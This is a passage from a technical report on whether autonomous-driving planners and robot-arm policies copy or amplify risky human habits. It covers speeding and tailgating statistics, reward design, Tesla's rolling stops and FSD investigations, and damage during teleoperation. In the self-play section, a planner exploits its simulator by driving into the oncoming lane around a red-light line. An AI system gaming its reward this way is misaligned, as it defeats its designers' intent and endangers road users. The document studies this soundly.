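| nuPlan (training) | 12.9 million | 1.32% | 1.32% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| DeepUrban | 0.9 million | 3.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.04% |

At face value, the Argoverse 2 training data contain about 34,000 road users who came within two seconds of a collision. The nuPlan training data are more than 1.5 times as large, but the share of such road users rounds to zero, which means there are fewer than 650.

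The cyclist figures probably look reassuring because most cars in the recordings never go near a cyclist. The median measured sideways distance to a cyclist was 1.75 metres in the nuPlan training data, and in every dataset except Lyft, at least a quarter of the distances were below 1.5 metres. Some of these distances may come from cars waiting behind a cyclist rather than passing one. The distances are still a better guide than the 0.01% figure to what a planner would learn, because a planner learns how to treat cyclists from the scenes that have cyclists in them.

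### What the counts can't show

A single speed threshold can count legal driving on a fast road as speeding and miss a driver doing 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) instead compares each vehicle's speed with the limit for its lane, using another large dataset, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. It excludes vehicles travelling at less than 80% of the limit, most of which were parked or stuck in traffic. Of the rest, nearly 40% exceeded the limit, mostly by a small amount and hardly ever by more than a third. That is far above the 1 to 6% in the table, but the datasets and the definitions of speeding both differ.

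Bogdoll and colleagues also checked whether drivers stayed three seconds behind the vehicle in front, as American safety advice recommends. Only slightly more than half always did. Time to collision does not detect close following, because a car that follows one second behind another at the same speed is not on course to hit it.

Sensor noise can make ordinary driving look reckless. In the Lyft data, some vehicles appear to travel at almost 100 m/s (360 km/h), and others appear to point the wrong way. Kurenkov and colleagues calculated speed from the change in position between frames, and acceleration from the change in speed. At ten frames a second, an error of just over three centimetres in a car's position in a single frame can push its calculated acceleration past 6 m/s², unless smoothing removes the error first. Real drivers rarely brake at 6 m/s² outside an emergency, and the drone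 footage shows practically none doing so, so it is hard to believe that one road user in nine did in Argoverse 2.

The same errors affect time to collision, which depends on speed and acceleration. Kurenkov and colleagues take the 0.42% in Argoverse 2 as a sign of a distinct driving pattern, but it could also reflect these errors, because Argoverse 2 has the highest rate of implausible accelerations.

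The counts also combine the recording car with everyone around it. Most planners learn only from the recording car, whose driver may well have been more careful than average, so the percentages do not measure what share of the demonstrations a planner copies are risky.

One exception is *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025), in which Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak added the paths of nearby cars to the training data of PLUTO, a planner that learns by imitation, favouring cars that turned a lot. On difficult nuPlan scenes, PLUTO's score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 83.9 to 91.3 out of 100 with 10,000 training scenes, and from 91.2 to 93.8 with 100,000. The researchers acknowledge that some of the added drivers may have been unsafe, and they did not try to remove them. The benefit of more varied examples apparently outweighed any harm from unsafe drivers, at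 least for collisions. The researchers did not report whether the planner sped more.

### What a clone does with the recordings

In *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues (2021) trained two small networks on recordings of one person driving a Toyota Prius along 29 kilometres of highway, using only the stretches where the driver was following another car. They then tested both networks in a simulated copy of the road. The network trained only to copy the driver (plain behaviour cloning) drifted out of its lane within a few seconds as its small errors compounded. The other was also penalised during training for planning a path outside the lane or into the car ahead, and it stayed in its lane.

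This second network reproduced the driver's main pattern but lost the quick variations around it, as expected from the averaging effect described earlier. If the driver had a habit of following too closely, the network would still have learned it, because the extra penalty applied only to paths that reached the car ahead.

Clones do copy speeding. *Plan-R1* (2025) shows a nuPlan scene in which the human driver exceeded the limit, and two imitation-trained planners, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner, did too. Plan-R1 also began by imitating human drivers, but its developers then removed the habit with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on explicit rules, and it kept to the limit. This is only one scene, so it doesn't show how often clones speed compared with the people they copied.

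### Adding a reward

Collisions are so rare in recordings of human driving that behaviour cloning discourages them only indirectly, as *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) points out. Reinforcement learning can penalise them directly. In an early large test of this idea, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a planner for the self-driving company Waymo on over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. They combined the two kinds of training in one objective:

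$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first part is the total reward over time, where $\gamma$ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. The second is the behaviour cloning objective, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The reward has only two terms. If $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, the collision term is

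$$R_{\text{collision}} = \min(d - 1,\ 0)$$

A car 40 centimetres from another vehicle therefore loses 0.6 points at that step, and a car more than a metre away loses nothing. The other term similarly penalises closeness to the edge of the road. Penalising closeness as well as contact builds a one-metre safety margin into the reward. But the margin is the same at every speed, so driving five metres behind a truck on a motorway incurs no penalty unless the gap shrinks to less than a metre.

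The researchers compared this planner with one trained by behaviour cloning, one trained only on the reward, and one trained by MGAIL, an imitation method in which the planner practises in simulation. The results below are for planners trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes. A failure is a collision or leaving the road.

| Training | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
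|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning plus reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined planner failed less than half as often as the behaviour clone, but across all scenes it did no better than MGAIL. It was also more timid than the human drivers it learned from and covered less ground, presumably because slowing down avoids penalties and the reward had no term for progress. When the researchers added a small reward for progress, the planner covered much more ground with little loss of safety, but a large one made performance worse.

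The reward did not cover traffic rules either, so the planner learned to respect red lights and lane markings entirely from imitation. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures from the combined planner and 40 from MGAIL by cause. Clipping the side of another object accounted for 16 of MGAIL's failures and 8 of the combined planner's, and leaving the road accounted for 8 and 2. Collisions caused by moving into the wrong lane or merging badly accounted for none of MGAIL's failures but 7 of the combined planner's. Red-light collisions were rare for both, with two for MGAIL and one for the combined planner. The sample is small, and the counts show the mix of each planner's failures, not how often it failed. Still, they fit the explanation that the reward improved the behavior it measured, while lane discipline, which it didn't measure, may have slipped.

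More recent planners show a similar pattern. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) describes a planner that combines imitation, reinforcement learning and a step for revising its own unsafe plans. On a standard set of nuPlan scenes, its collision figure was 2.04, about a quarter lower than the 2.70 for SMART, an imitation-based model. The two planners' scores for keeping to the speed limit were nearly the same, at 97.49 out of 100 for CorrectionPlanner and 97.38 for SMART.

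One reason speed may not improve is that some rewards barely change with it. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested a common kind of reward, which scores the path a planner proposes. The researchers made the first part of each of 300 recorded human paths 1 m/s faster, and the average score changed by less than 0.001. Training with such a reward could shift a car's speed without visibly affecting its score.

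A planner trained with that reward completed 78.1% of the test drives in simulation. Rewarding the results of carrying out each plan instead raised the figure to 94.4%, and adding a term that keeps the planner's movements close to the human's raised it to 95.2%. This term guards against drift in speed, but it also holds the planner to the speed the human chose, even if that speed was illegal.

Reinforcement learning can also make driving more aggressive when that is the aim. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a planner fine-tuned on examples of aggressive human driving. After reinforcement learning, it drove much faster, and in one scene it changed lanes to overtake where it had not done so before. On average, its plans were closer to the aggressive drivers' paths than those of a version that had only imitated the same data,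 with a mean error of 1.12 compared with 1.25. The planner moved towards its new demonstrators, but the reported figures do not show that it became more aggressive than they were, which would be amplification. To establish that, the researchers would have to compare its speed with the aggressive drivers' speeds in the same scenes.

### Planners that never saw a human drive

Self-play makes it possible to check whether risky habits come only from human demonstrations. In self-play, one policy controls all the vehicles in a simulation and learns by reinforcement learning from what happens to each of them, without any demonstrations. If demonstrations were the only source of risky habits, this policy should have none.

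*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a system built at Apple that drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days. Its reward covers reaching a destination, avoiding collisions, staying in lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. The weight on each term varies randomly between simulated drivers, so some are cautious and others are willing to run a red light. The policy receives these weights as an input, which lets the developers choose a cautious style afterwards.

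Gigaflow was trained without human data and beat the best specialised planners on three public benchmarks. In scenes from the Waymo data, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 runs, and its developers judged five of them to be both avoidable and its fault. When every driver was a copy of Gigaflow set to prioritise safety, it averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but they share the road with other people, who may drive differently and less carefully than they do.

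Self-play planners can still invent shortcuts. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained smaller models in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised any car that touched it. Some cars learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive around the line. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations and found that about 16% were of this type. Most of the others came from a mismatch between the simulator's rules and those of the test. Driving around the line is reward hacking, and the planner can't have copied it from demonstrations because it was trained without any.

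The planner also ran stop signs. The researchers had deliberately set no penalty for this, because most of the signs in Tartu require drivers to give way rather than stop. In 62% of the 117 violations they watched, there was nobody to give way to. In another 24%, the car did stop for other traffic, but before or after the sign. The other 14% were dangerous. A planner can learn this habit from a reward for progress, without a human example, because driving through an empty junction saves time. This is relevant to Tesla's rolling stops. At pedestrian crossings, the planner stopped for someone waiting at the kerb in only 39% of tests.

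Gigaflow hardly ever ran red lights, even though Sisask and colleagues believe its reward for red lights was very similar to theirs. They don't know why the results differed. Their models were about a tenth of the size and were trained on far less simulated driving, so scale might be part of the reason.

Human data can make a planner trained by self-play more cautious. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, gave their planner a simple reward of one point for reaching its destination and minus one for a collision or leaving the road. They trained one version on this reward alone. For the other, they first trained a behaviour clone on a small amount of human driving from the Waymo data, then added a KL penalty that kept the self-play planner close to the clone. They tested both versions in 10,000 new scenes among recorded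 human traffic.

| Training | Human driving used | Collisions that were the planner's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with a KL penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with a KL penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% |
| SMART (imitation) | 52 days | 1.6% |

The version without human data drove fast and squeezed through narrow gaps. It finished its drives in an average of 3.8 seconds, compared with 6.4 for the version with human data, because a reward that loses value over time encourages hurrying. Its crashes were also worse. About 50 involved a change of speed above 15 mph, where serious injuries become much more likely, compared with about one for the other version. The version with human data kept longer following distances and gave way at junctions, although its reward had no term for either. With 30 minutes of data, it left the road slightly more often than the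 version without, in 1.4% of scenes compared with 0.6%.

Here the reward caused the risky driving, and the human demonstrations reduced it. The planner also had far fewer collisions than the clone it was tied to, so the penalty did not force it to keep all of the clone's faults. The human data came only from Waymo's recording cars, which Cornelisse and colleagues chose because they tend to have the highest-quality paths. Demonstrations from drivers who tailgate might have had a very different effect.

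### Scoring a planner by its distance from the human

Researchers often grade a planner by how far its path is from the one the human took. The recorded path therefore has an error of zero, whatever the driver did. Suppose a person drives at 60 km/h where the limit is 50. A planner that keeps to the limit scores worse than one that copies the driver exactly, because it falls behind by 2.8 metres every second. After four seconds it is 11 metres away, with an average error of about 5.6 metres. If the same distance is a term in the reward, as in *Alpamayo-R1*, reinforcement learning will push the planner towards the human's speed unless another term outweighs it.

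Some scores that look more objective have a similar bias. As Sonmez and colleagues explain, nuPlan measures progress by comparing the planner's distance with the human's. In the example above, the planner that keeps to the speed limit covers only 83% of the human's distance. nuPlan also scores compliance with the speed limit, which offsets this at least in part. But its scoring ignores red lights, according to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues. They point out that running a red light can raise a planner's score, because nuPlan strongly rewards progress and penalises hard braking. If the human ran the light, a planner that stops would lose progress and get no credit for stopping.

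This matters more when violations are common. If almost all the recorded drivers stop at red lights, a score based on closeness to their driving will mostly reward stopping. Mild speeding is a bigger concern because nearly 40% of the drivers in Bogdoll and colleagues' sample were over the limit.

Closeness to human driving is also a poor guide to safety in general. Cornelisse and colleagues scored planners on how closely their behaviour matched the statistics of human driving. SMART scored highest, at 0.755, but caused more than twice as many collisions as self-play with 30 minutes of human data, which scored 0.725. Gigaflow's paths in the Waymo scenes were on average 5.87 metres from the human's, but on a combined safety measure devised by its developers, it scored 99.16% and the human recordings scored at most 99.07%. Labelling errors probably account for some of the recordings' lost points,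 since Bogdoll and colleagues found vehicles in the Waymo data that appear to overlap.

Staying close to human driving helps a planner learn behaviour that is hard to write into a reward, such as giving way politely, and it need not make the planner much worse at reaching its goal. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that a mild penalty for departing from human behaviour cut a self-play planner's average distance from the human path by about 60%, while the share of drives that reached their goal fell by only one percentage point. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving to supply part of the reward. A planner trained this way has an incentive to do whatever is typical in the recordings, so it could be rewarded for common violations but not for rare ones.

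The simplest check is to run the human recordings through the same rule tests as the planner. Scenes where the human broke a rule could then count towards the rule score but not the closeness score. Developers could also remove those scenes from the training data. Kurenkov and colleagues designed their thresholds partly for this kind of filtering, but they did not train a planner on the filtered data, so they can't say how much safer that planner would be. A filter based on their thresholds would also discard many recordings of careful drivers because sensor errors put their cars in the wrong position.

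## Tesla and the rolling stop

Tesla's cars have rolled through stop signs under two different kinds of software. Engineers programmed the earlier kind to do it as a feature, which Tesla recalled in 2022. In 2023, a Tesla rolled through a stop sign while running software that had learned to drive from video of people, who rarely stop completely. Only the 2023 behaviour could be a copied habit, and the public evidence that it was copied is suggestive but incomplete.

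### The feature that engineers wrote

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driver-assistance software. It can steer, brake and navigate on most roads, but the driver has to keep watching and remains responsible. In October 2020 Tesla sent a small group of owners an update with a "rolling stop" feature, which let the car pass through an all-way stop (a junction with a stop sign on every approach) without stopping.

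Tesla supplied details of the feature to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The car could roll through a junction at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if seven conditions were met. The driver had to have switched the feature on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. The car had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be good enough, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car made a full stop.

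After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles. Tesla disabled the rolling-stop feature with a software update and said it knew of no related crashes or injuries. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Claims Journal, *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs*, 2022). He said the car simply slowed to about 2 mph and carried on if the view was clear.

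Tesla's engineers may well have had human drivers in mind when they designed the rolling-stop feature, but no training process copied the habit, so the system neither inherited nor amplified it. Tesla could also remove it easily by switching off one function. A habit that a neural network has learned is spread across its parameters and can't be switched off that way.

### The network that learned from drivers

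By early 2023 Tesla was replacing its hand-written driving rules with a neural network that imitated human drivers, using 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. This account comes from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, which the blogger Philip Greenspun quotes. The team found that the network worked poorly with fewer than a million video clips and began to work very well after 1.5 million.

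In August 2023 Musk streamed a drive through Palo Alto in a car running version 12 of FSD, with Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the software team, beside him. Kothari (2023) describes the drive in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*. Musk said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of code for controlling the car, while version 12 had almost none, and no line telling it to stop at a stop sign. At one junction the car slowed for a stop sign, then drove over the painted line without stopping. Elluswamy said that, in Tesla's data, only 0.5% of people actually stop. According to Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk had first said 5%, and Elluswamy corrected him.

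It isn't clear exactly what the 0.5% measures, and Tesla hasn't published the data behind it. Kothari describes it as the share of people who stop at stop signs, but Notebookcheck describes it as the share who stop completely at all of them. If Notebookcheck's version is right, most stops in the data could still be complete, because a driver who makes a full stop nine times out of ten has only about a 0.5% chance of doing so at 50 signs in a row. The calculations below assume that 0.5% of all approaches to a stop sign end in a full stop, which is the worst case for a system that imitates people.

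On that assumption, an exact behaviour clone would stop fully at one sign in 200, as its demonstrators do. Imitation tends to neglect rare behaviour, which here is the legal full stop. But even a car that rolled through every stop sign would do so barely more often than its demonstrators. It could still make the habit worse by rolling through faster than people do, or at busier junctions.

Musk also said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it, but the car in the demonstration rolled through one. One incident isn't enough to tell whether the extra training was too weak or the car misjudged the junction. Later in the drive, the car almost ran a red light, and Musk had to intervene.

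### How much curation would it take?

According to the passage that Greenspun quotes, people in Buffalo, New York, graded videos of Tesla customers' driving, and only the videos with good grades went into training. Musk told the graders to look for things "a five-star Uber driver would do". This should remove a lot of bad driving, but it may do little about rolling stops. If almost nobody stops completely, most five-star drivers don't either. Passengers give five stars for a smooth, calm ride, and few would mark a driver down for creeping past a stop sign at walking pace.

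If drivers make a full stop on 0.5% of their approaches to stop signs, Tesla would have to screen two million approaches to find 10,000 examples. At ten seconds a clip, human graders would need over 5,500 hours. But a car can record its own speed, so a simple program could pick out the clips in which that speed reached zero. Tesla had almost two million cars on the road at the time. If each came to one stop sign a day, the fleet would make about 10,000 full stops daily.

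Having found the full stops, Tesla would need to make them count for more. If each full stop has weight $w$ in the training loss and each rolling stop has weight 1, the share of the total weight that goes to full stops is

$$\frac{0.005\,w}{0.005\,w + 0.995}$$

| Share of full stops wanted | Weight needed on each full stop |
|---|---|
| 50% | 199 |
| 90% | 1,791 |
| 99% | 19,701 |

These weights apply if the network reproduces the mix of actions it trains on. If it instead always chose the more probable action, any weight above 199 would make it stop every time. Real planners output a continuous path rather than choosing between two actions, so their behavior would probably fall between these two cases.

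Deleting the rolling stops is an alternative, but the graders would have to be very accurate. Suppose they keep every full stop and, by mistake, 1% of the rolling stops. Because rolling stops are 199 times as common, they would still make up two thirds of the remaining clips. To get a dataset with 99% full stops, the graders could let through only about one rolling stop in 20,000.

Most drivers who stop fully at a stop sign probably do so because somebody is in the way. If that accounts for nine full stops in ten, only one approach in 2,000 shows a driver stopping fully at an empty junction, and collecting 10,000 such examples would mean screening 20 million approaches. Giving all full stops the same extra weight would mainly teach the car to stop for traffic.

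Tesla can avoid much of this by recording its own demonstrations. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, describes a programme in which trained operators had driven nearly 2 million miles by hand in Europe to produce high-quality training data. An operator who stops fully at every sign, whether or not the intersection is busy, supplies a usable example each time instead of once in 200 times.

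The same document has some evidence of how well the training works. Between June and November 2025, Tesla tested FSD on fixed routes in six European cities. FSD passed 2,516 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, or 92.9%, the second-lowest rate among 24 types of test. Tesla's description of the stop-sign test calls for a complete stop, and a test counted as a failure if the safety driver had to take over for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. If the safety drivers enforced the complete stop strictly, FSD stopped far more often than the drivers in Elluswamy's figure, so the training had overcome most of the human habit. But the safety drivers may have let near-stops pass, in which case the rate of full stops was below 92.9%. Tesla doesn't break down the 191 failures, so they could be rolling stops, signs the car missed, or failures to give way.

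### The American investigation

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation (PE25012) into traffic violations by cars using FSD. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), and began with 58 reported incidents. Fourteen of these involved a crash or fire, and 23 people were injured, none fatally. In most of the reports, the car entered a junction against a red light or moved into a lane for oncoming traffic. In six crashes, a car using FSD ran a red light and collided with other vehicles in the junction.

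By 3 December 2025, when NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, the reports had grown to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, according to the agency's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Some of these may describe the same incident. The investigation was still active in May 2026, when Carrier Management published a Reuters report on FSD. In October 2026 NHTSA was also reviewing a petition that accused Tesla's driverless Robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. The fleet concerned has about 1,000 vehicles, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026).

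Nobody can calculate a violation rate from these reports. Tesla owners had driven more than 6.5 billion miles with FSD by the time of the European submission, and nobody knows what fraction of violations they reported. Owners are also more likely to report violations that alarm them. They may well complain if their car drives into oncoming traffic, but they probably won't if it rolls past a stop sign at an empty junction, especially if they do the same. An investigation that starts from complaints is therefore likely to miss the habits that most drivers share.

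### The Belgian test

The Belgian road-safety group johanna.be looked for everyday violations directly. It campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, and it tested FSD over three days in July 2026, covering about 400 kilometres. It chose streets where low speed matters most to people on foot or on bicycles. johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) gives the main results:

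- In the Brussels region, FSD exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h road segments. Its average speed on those segments was 44 km/h, and it was higher still when traffic was flowing freely.
- In residential zones with a 20 km/h limit, it exceeded the limit in 42% of cases.
- On cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists, it repeatedly tried to overtake them.

The group cites a World Health Organization estimate that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is almost six times as likely to die as one hit at 30. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, adds that FSD showed the driver the wrong limit in 90% of the 30 km/h zones. It often recognised the roadside 30 sign but then displayed a limit of 50. It didn't show the correct limit on any of the six cycle streets, and the supervising driver had to abort several attempts to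 overtake. Apart from these violations, the group found FSD cautious and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists, and it often gave way to them.

Tesla didn't respond when Reuters asked about the test, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). Earlier in September, Tesla had released a study concluding that cars using FSD don't speed excessively and match the surrounding traffic. In its European submission, Tesla asked for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to keep up with traffic. As evidence, it examined 708 random European samples in which FSD was over the limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, FSD was no faster than the median vehicle around it.

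In this defence, Tesla concedes that a car that matches the surrounding drivers will speed when they do. Tesla presents this as a deliberate choice, which can be reasonable on a motorway, where a much slower car is a hazard, but is harder to justify in a residential street.

Tesla also points to its crash record. On North American roads other than highways, it reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than when people drove Teslas by hand with safety features on. But Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't control for traffic, weather or time of day, and drivers choose when to use FSD. In Europe, its engineers drove about a million miles on FSD without a collision that Tesla blamed on the software. At the rates Tesla gives, its European customers driving by hand would have only about one collision over that distance, so having none is weak evidence. A car can also crash less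 often than people do and still break speed limits more often.

European regulators had approved the system before the test. The Flemish mobility minister, Annick De Ridder, said it "exhibits a defensive driving style" and can react faster than people in some situations (The Brussels Times, *Flanders approves use of self-driving Teslas on public roads*, 2026). She relied largely on data from the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, and added a shorter Belgian test period.

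The RDW tested FSD much more extensively than johanna.be did. Its testing took over 18 months and included more than 1,000 test runs, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. The RDW concluded that FSD was at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems, citing its strict monitoring of the driver. That conclusion applies to the car and an attentive driver together, so it doesn't rule out bad habits in the software. After the Belgian report, the RDW said it would consider the findings as part of its monitoring. A spokesman for the Flemish ministry called FSD "a learning system" and said the driver remains fully responsible.

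The minister and the campaigners may both be right about FSD's driving style, because it can give way generously to a cyclist and still drive too fast for the street.

### Habit or misperception?

No public document traces any of these violations to Tesla's training data. The case that the network copied them from human drivers is that Tesla trains it to imitate people, and people commit some of the same violations.

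Rolling stops are the best candidate for a risky habit that Tesla's system learned from human drivers. Tesla's staff linked them to human driving, and few human habits are as common. But if Tesla's training rewards progress, that reward could also be the cause, as it was for the self-play planner in Tartu.

Speeding is harder to interpret. It is common among human drivers, including those in the public datasets, so an imitation-trained network could easily pick it up. However, the Belgian results could also come from a simple error about the limit. FSD averaged 44 km/h in zones where it usually displayed a limit of 50, so its speed would have been legal if that limit were correct. If it also drove at 44 in the few zones where it displayed 30, that would suggest a mistaken limit wasn't the cause. This still wouldn't be conclusive, because the displayed limit may not control the speed in a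 network trained end to end, from camera images to driving.

Tesla's priorities may also matter. Five former data labellers, who marked good and bad driving in the company's videos, told Reuters that clips of FSD regularly showed speeding and that engineers and others above them treated it as a low-priority problem. One said that labellers regularly saw cars exceed the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced "Mad Max", a setting for more aggressive driving. Reuters didn't see the clips. If these accounts are right, some of the speeding came from a setting that Tesla deliberately offered, and better demonstrations wouldn't have removed it. Curation would also have been weak on speeding, since people filter out only the driving they consider bad.

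The car may overtake cyclists on cycle streets because this is legal on most other streets and it doesn't recognise the difference. In that case, the demonstrations needn't contain any illegal overtaking. Belgium isn't among the eight European countries where Tesla reports the most training and test mileage, so the training data may include few Belgian cycle streets. It is also possible that Belgian drivers often break the ban on overtaking and the network copied them.

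The red-light violations look more like failures of perception. Some owners complained that the car's screen showed the wrong colour for the light, and several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. A general habit of running red lights would be unlikely to cluster like that, but the cameras could repeatedly misread an oddly placed signal. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. In some other incidents, though, the car stopped completely and then entered the junction on red. American drivers are usually allowed to turn right on red after stopping, so the recordings probably contain many cars that stop at a red light and then go. A network could learn that pattern from lawful driving and apply it when it shouldn't.

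People seldom drive into oncoming lanes by habit, so those incidents also suggest confusion about the road. A University of Queensland account (2026) describes similar errors during its author's 100-day test of FSD. Almost every time the car approached a small local bridge, it weaved from side to side. Drivers cross the bridge without thinking about it, so the car probably didn't copy the weaving from them. The car also had trouble with speed limits that apply only at certain times, such as those near schools.

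Tesla's logs could settle some of these questions. NHTSA has asked the company for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The agency wants to know how the system classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether it classified them correctly, and what the car planned to do. The fault was in perception if the system classified a red light as green, and in the driving policy if it classified the light correctly but still planned to go.

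Tesla still couldn't tell from the logs where a faulty policy came from. To find out, it would need to measure how often the violation occurs at each stage of training, and to train a second network without the clips that contain it. Stop signs would be a good place to start, because a full stop is easy to measure. Tesla could train one copy of the network on all its stop-sign clips and another with the rolling stops removed, then compare how often each stops at an empty junction.

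## Robot arms taught by remote control

Unlike a self-driving car, a robot arm has to touch things to do its job, so a recording of an arm putting a box on a shelf can look fine even if the arm pressed too hard or knocked a glass on the way. Many such recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control, often watching through cameras. The operator usually can't feel what the robot touches and may not see everything it hits.

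*ExoStart* (Si, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much remote control handicaps people. The researchers built a glove with rigid, jointed segments that match a three-fingered robot hand. The wearer could handle real objects directly or use the glove to steer a simulated robot. Working directly, the operator unscrewed a nut in all ten attempts, taking 15 seconds on average. By remote control, the operator succeeded in four of ten attempts, and the successful ones took 393 seconds on average. The operator also turned a cube over in the hand in all ten direct attempts, but never managed it by remote control. The researchers attribute the difference to the forces the wearer feels.

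They didn't measure damage, but a person who can't feel contact is probably also rougher. If developers keep every recording in which the robot finished the task, the rough ones go into the training data.

### How a simulator computes damage

*OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reveals rough handling by adding a damage calculation to two existing robot simulators. It comes with 32 household tasks, most of which can be done either quickly, at the risk of breaking something, or more carefully, without that risk.

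The robot and every object start with a health of 100. At each time step the simulator subtracts any damage caused by force, temperature or liquid. An object with several parts has the health of its most damaged part, so a cabinet with a ruined door counts as ruined.

To compute damage from force, the simulator splits each contact force on a part into two components. One lies along the direction in which the part is accelerating, and is large when a knock or a drop changes its motion. The other is at right angles to that direction and captures squeezing or steady pressure. If $F_\parallel$ and $F_\perp$ are the totals over all contacts, the damage in one step is

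$$d = \Lambda\,\max\big(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\ 0\big)$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the part is to each kind of force, $E$ is the load it can bear, and $\Lambda$ is the health it loses per step for each unit of load above $E$. For a wineglass, the researchers chose $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$, $E = 15$ and $\Lambda = 100$. A knock with $F_\parallel = 10$ and $F_\perp = 12$ produces a load of 16, one above the limit, so the glass loses all 100 points at once. The robot can bear a load of 70 and has a $\Lambda$ of 0.2. At a load of 80, it loses two points per step, so it survives a brief push but not fifty steps at that load.

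Heat and water work in a similar way. A laptop can touch up to 20 simulated water particles without losing points, but at every step it loses five points for each particle above 20.

The researchers set these values by hand for each object and acknowledge that the formulas only approximate real breakage. The scores are more useful for comparing two ways of handling the same glass than for predicting whether a real glass would break.

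### Showing operators the damage

Human operators controlled robot arms remotely to record demonstrations of five tasks: shelving a cereal box among fragile objects, lifting an egg, putting wood on a fire, pouring water near a laptop and wiping a counter. For half of the recordings, the screen showed a live health bar for each object, and the software could tint damaged objects red. Objects outside the camera's view had bars too, such as a wine bottle that had fallen behind the furniture. For the other half, the operators saw only the video. The paper's conclusion gives the total as 450 demonstrations, but the counts for the separate tasks add up to 360.

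Balaji and colleagues write that the health bars made the demonstrations significantly safer, but they don't report how much damage the operators did with and without them. The evidence is indirect and comes from policies trained on the recordings. The researchers trained the same kind of imitation network on five versions of the data:

- only the recordings made with health bars
- only the recordings made without them
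- all the recordings
- all the recordings except those in which any object's health fell below 95
- all the recordings, minus the individual moments that led to damage within the next eight steps.

The researchers ran each policy 30 times per task and counted how often it finished, and how often it finished safely, with every object's health still above 95. The policies trained on all the recordings, or only on those made without health bars, usually finished but often did damage. On the wiping task, the policy trained on all the recordings finished every time, but only 35% of its runs were safe. On the shelving task, the policy trained only on recordings made without health bars finished safely 13% of the time.

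Policies trained on the other three datasets completed tasks safely substantially more often, with little loss in overall completions. On the shelf, the policy trained without health bars kept pushing the box towards the fragile objects. When the researchers removed the recordings that showed damage and trained a policy on the rest, it more often headed for the other side, where only a paper bag was in the way.

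We cannot tell whether the policies for these five tasks inherited the operators' roughness or amplified it, because the damage rate in the demonstrations is missing. That rate is available for a sixth task, in which a robot learned to move a cup of water from 50 teleoperated demonstrations. Of these, 25 were safe and 25 unsafe, for a contamination ratio of 50%. The resulting policy completed the task every time but was unsafe in 80% of its attempts. By the definitions used here, it amplified the unsafe behavior during imitation, before the robot had received any reward.

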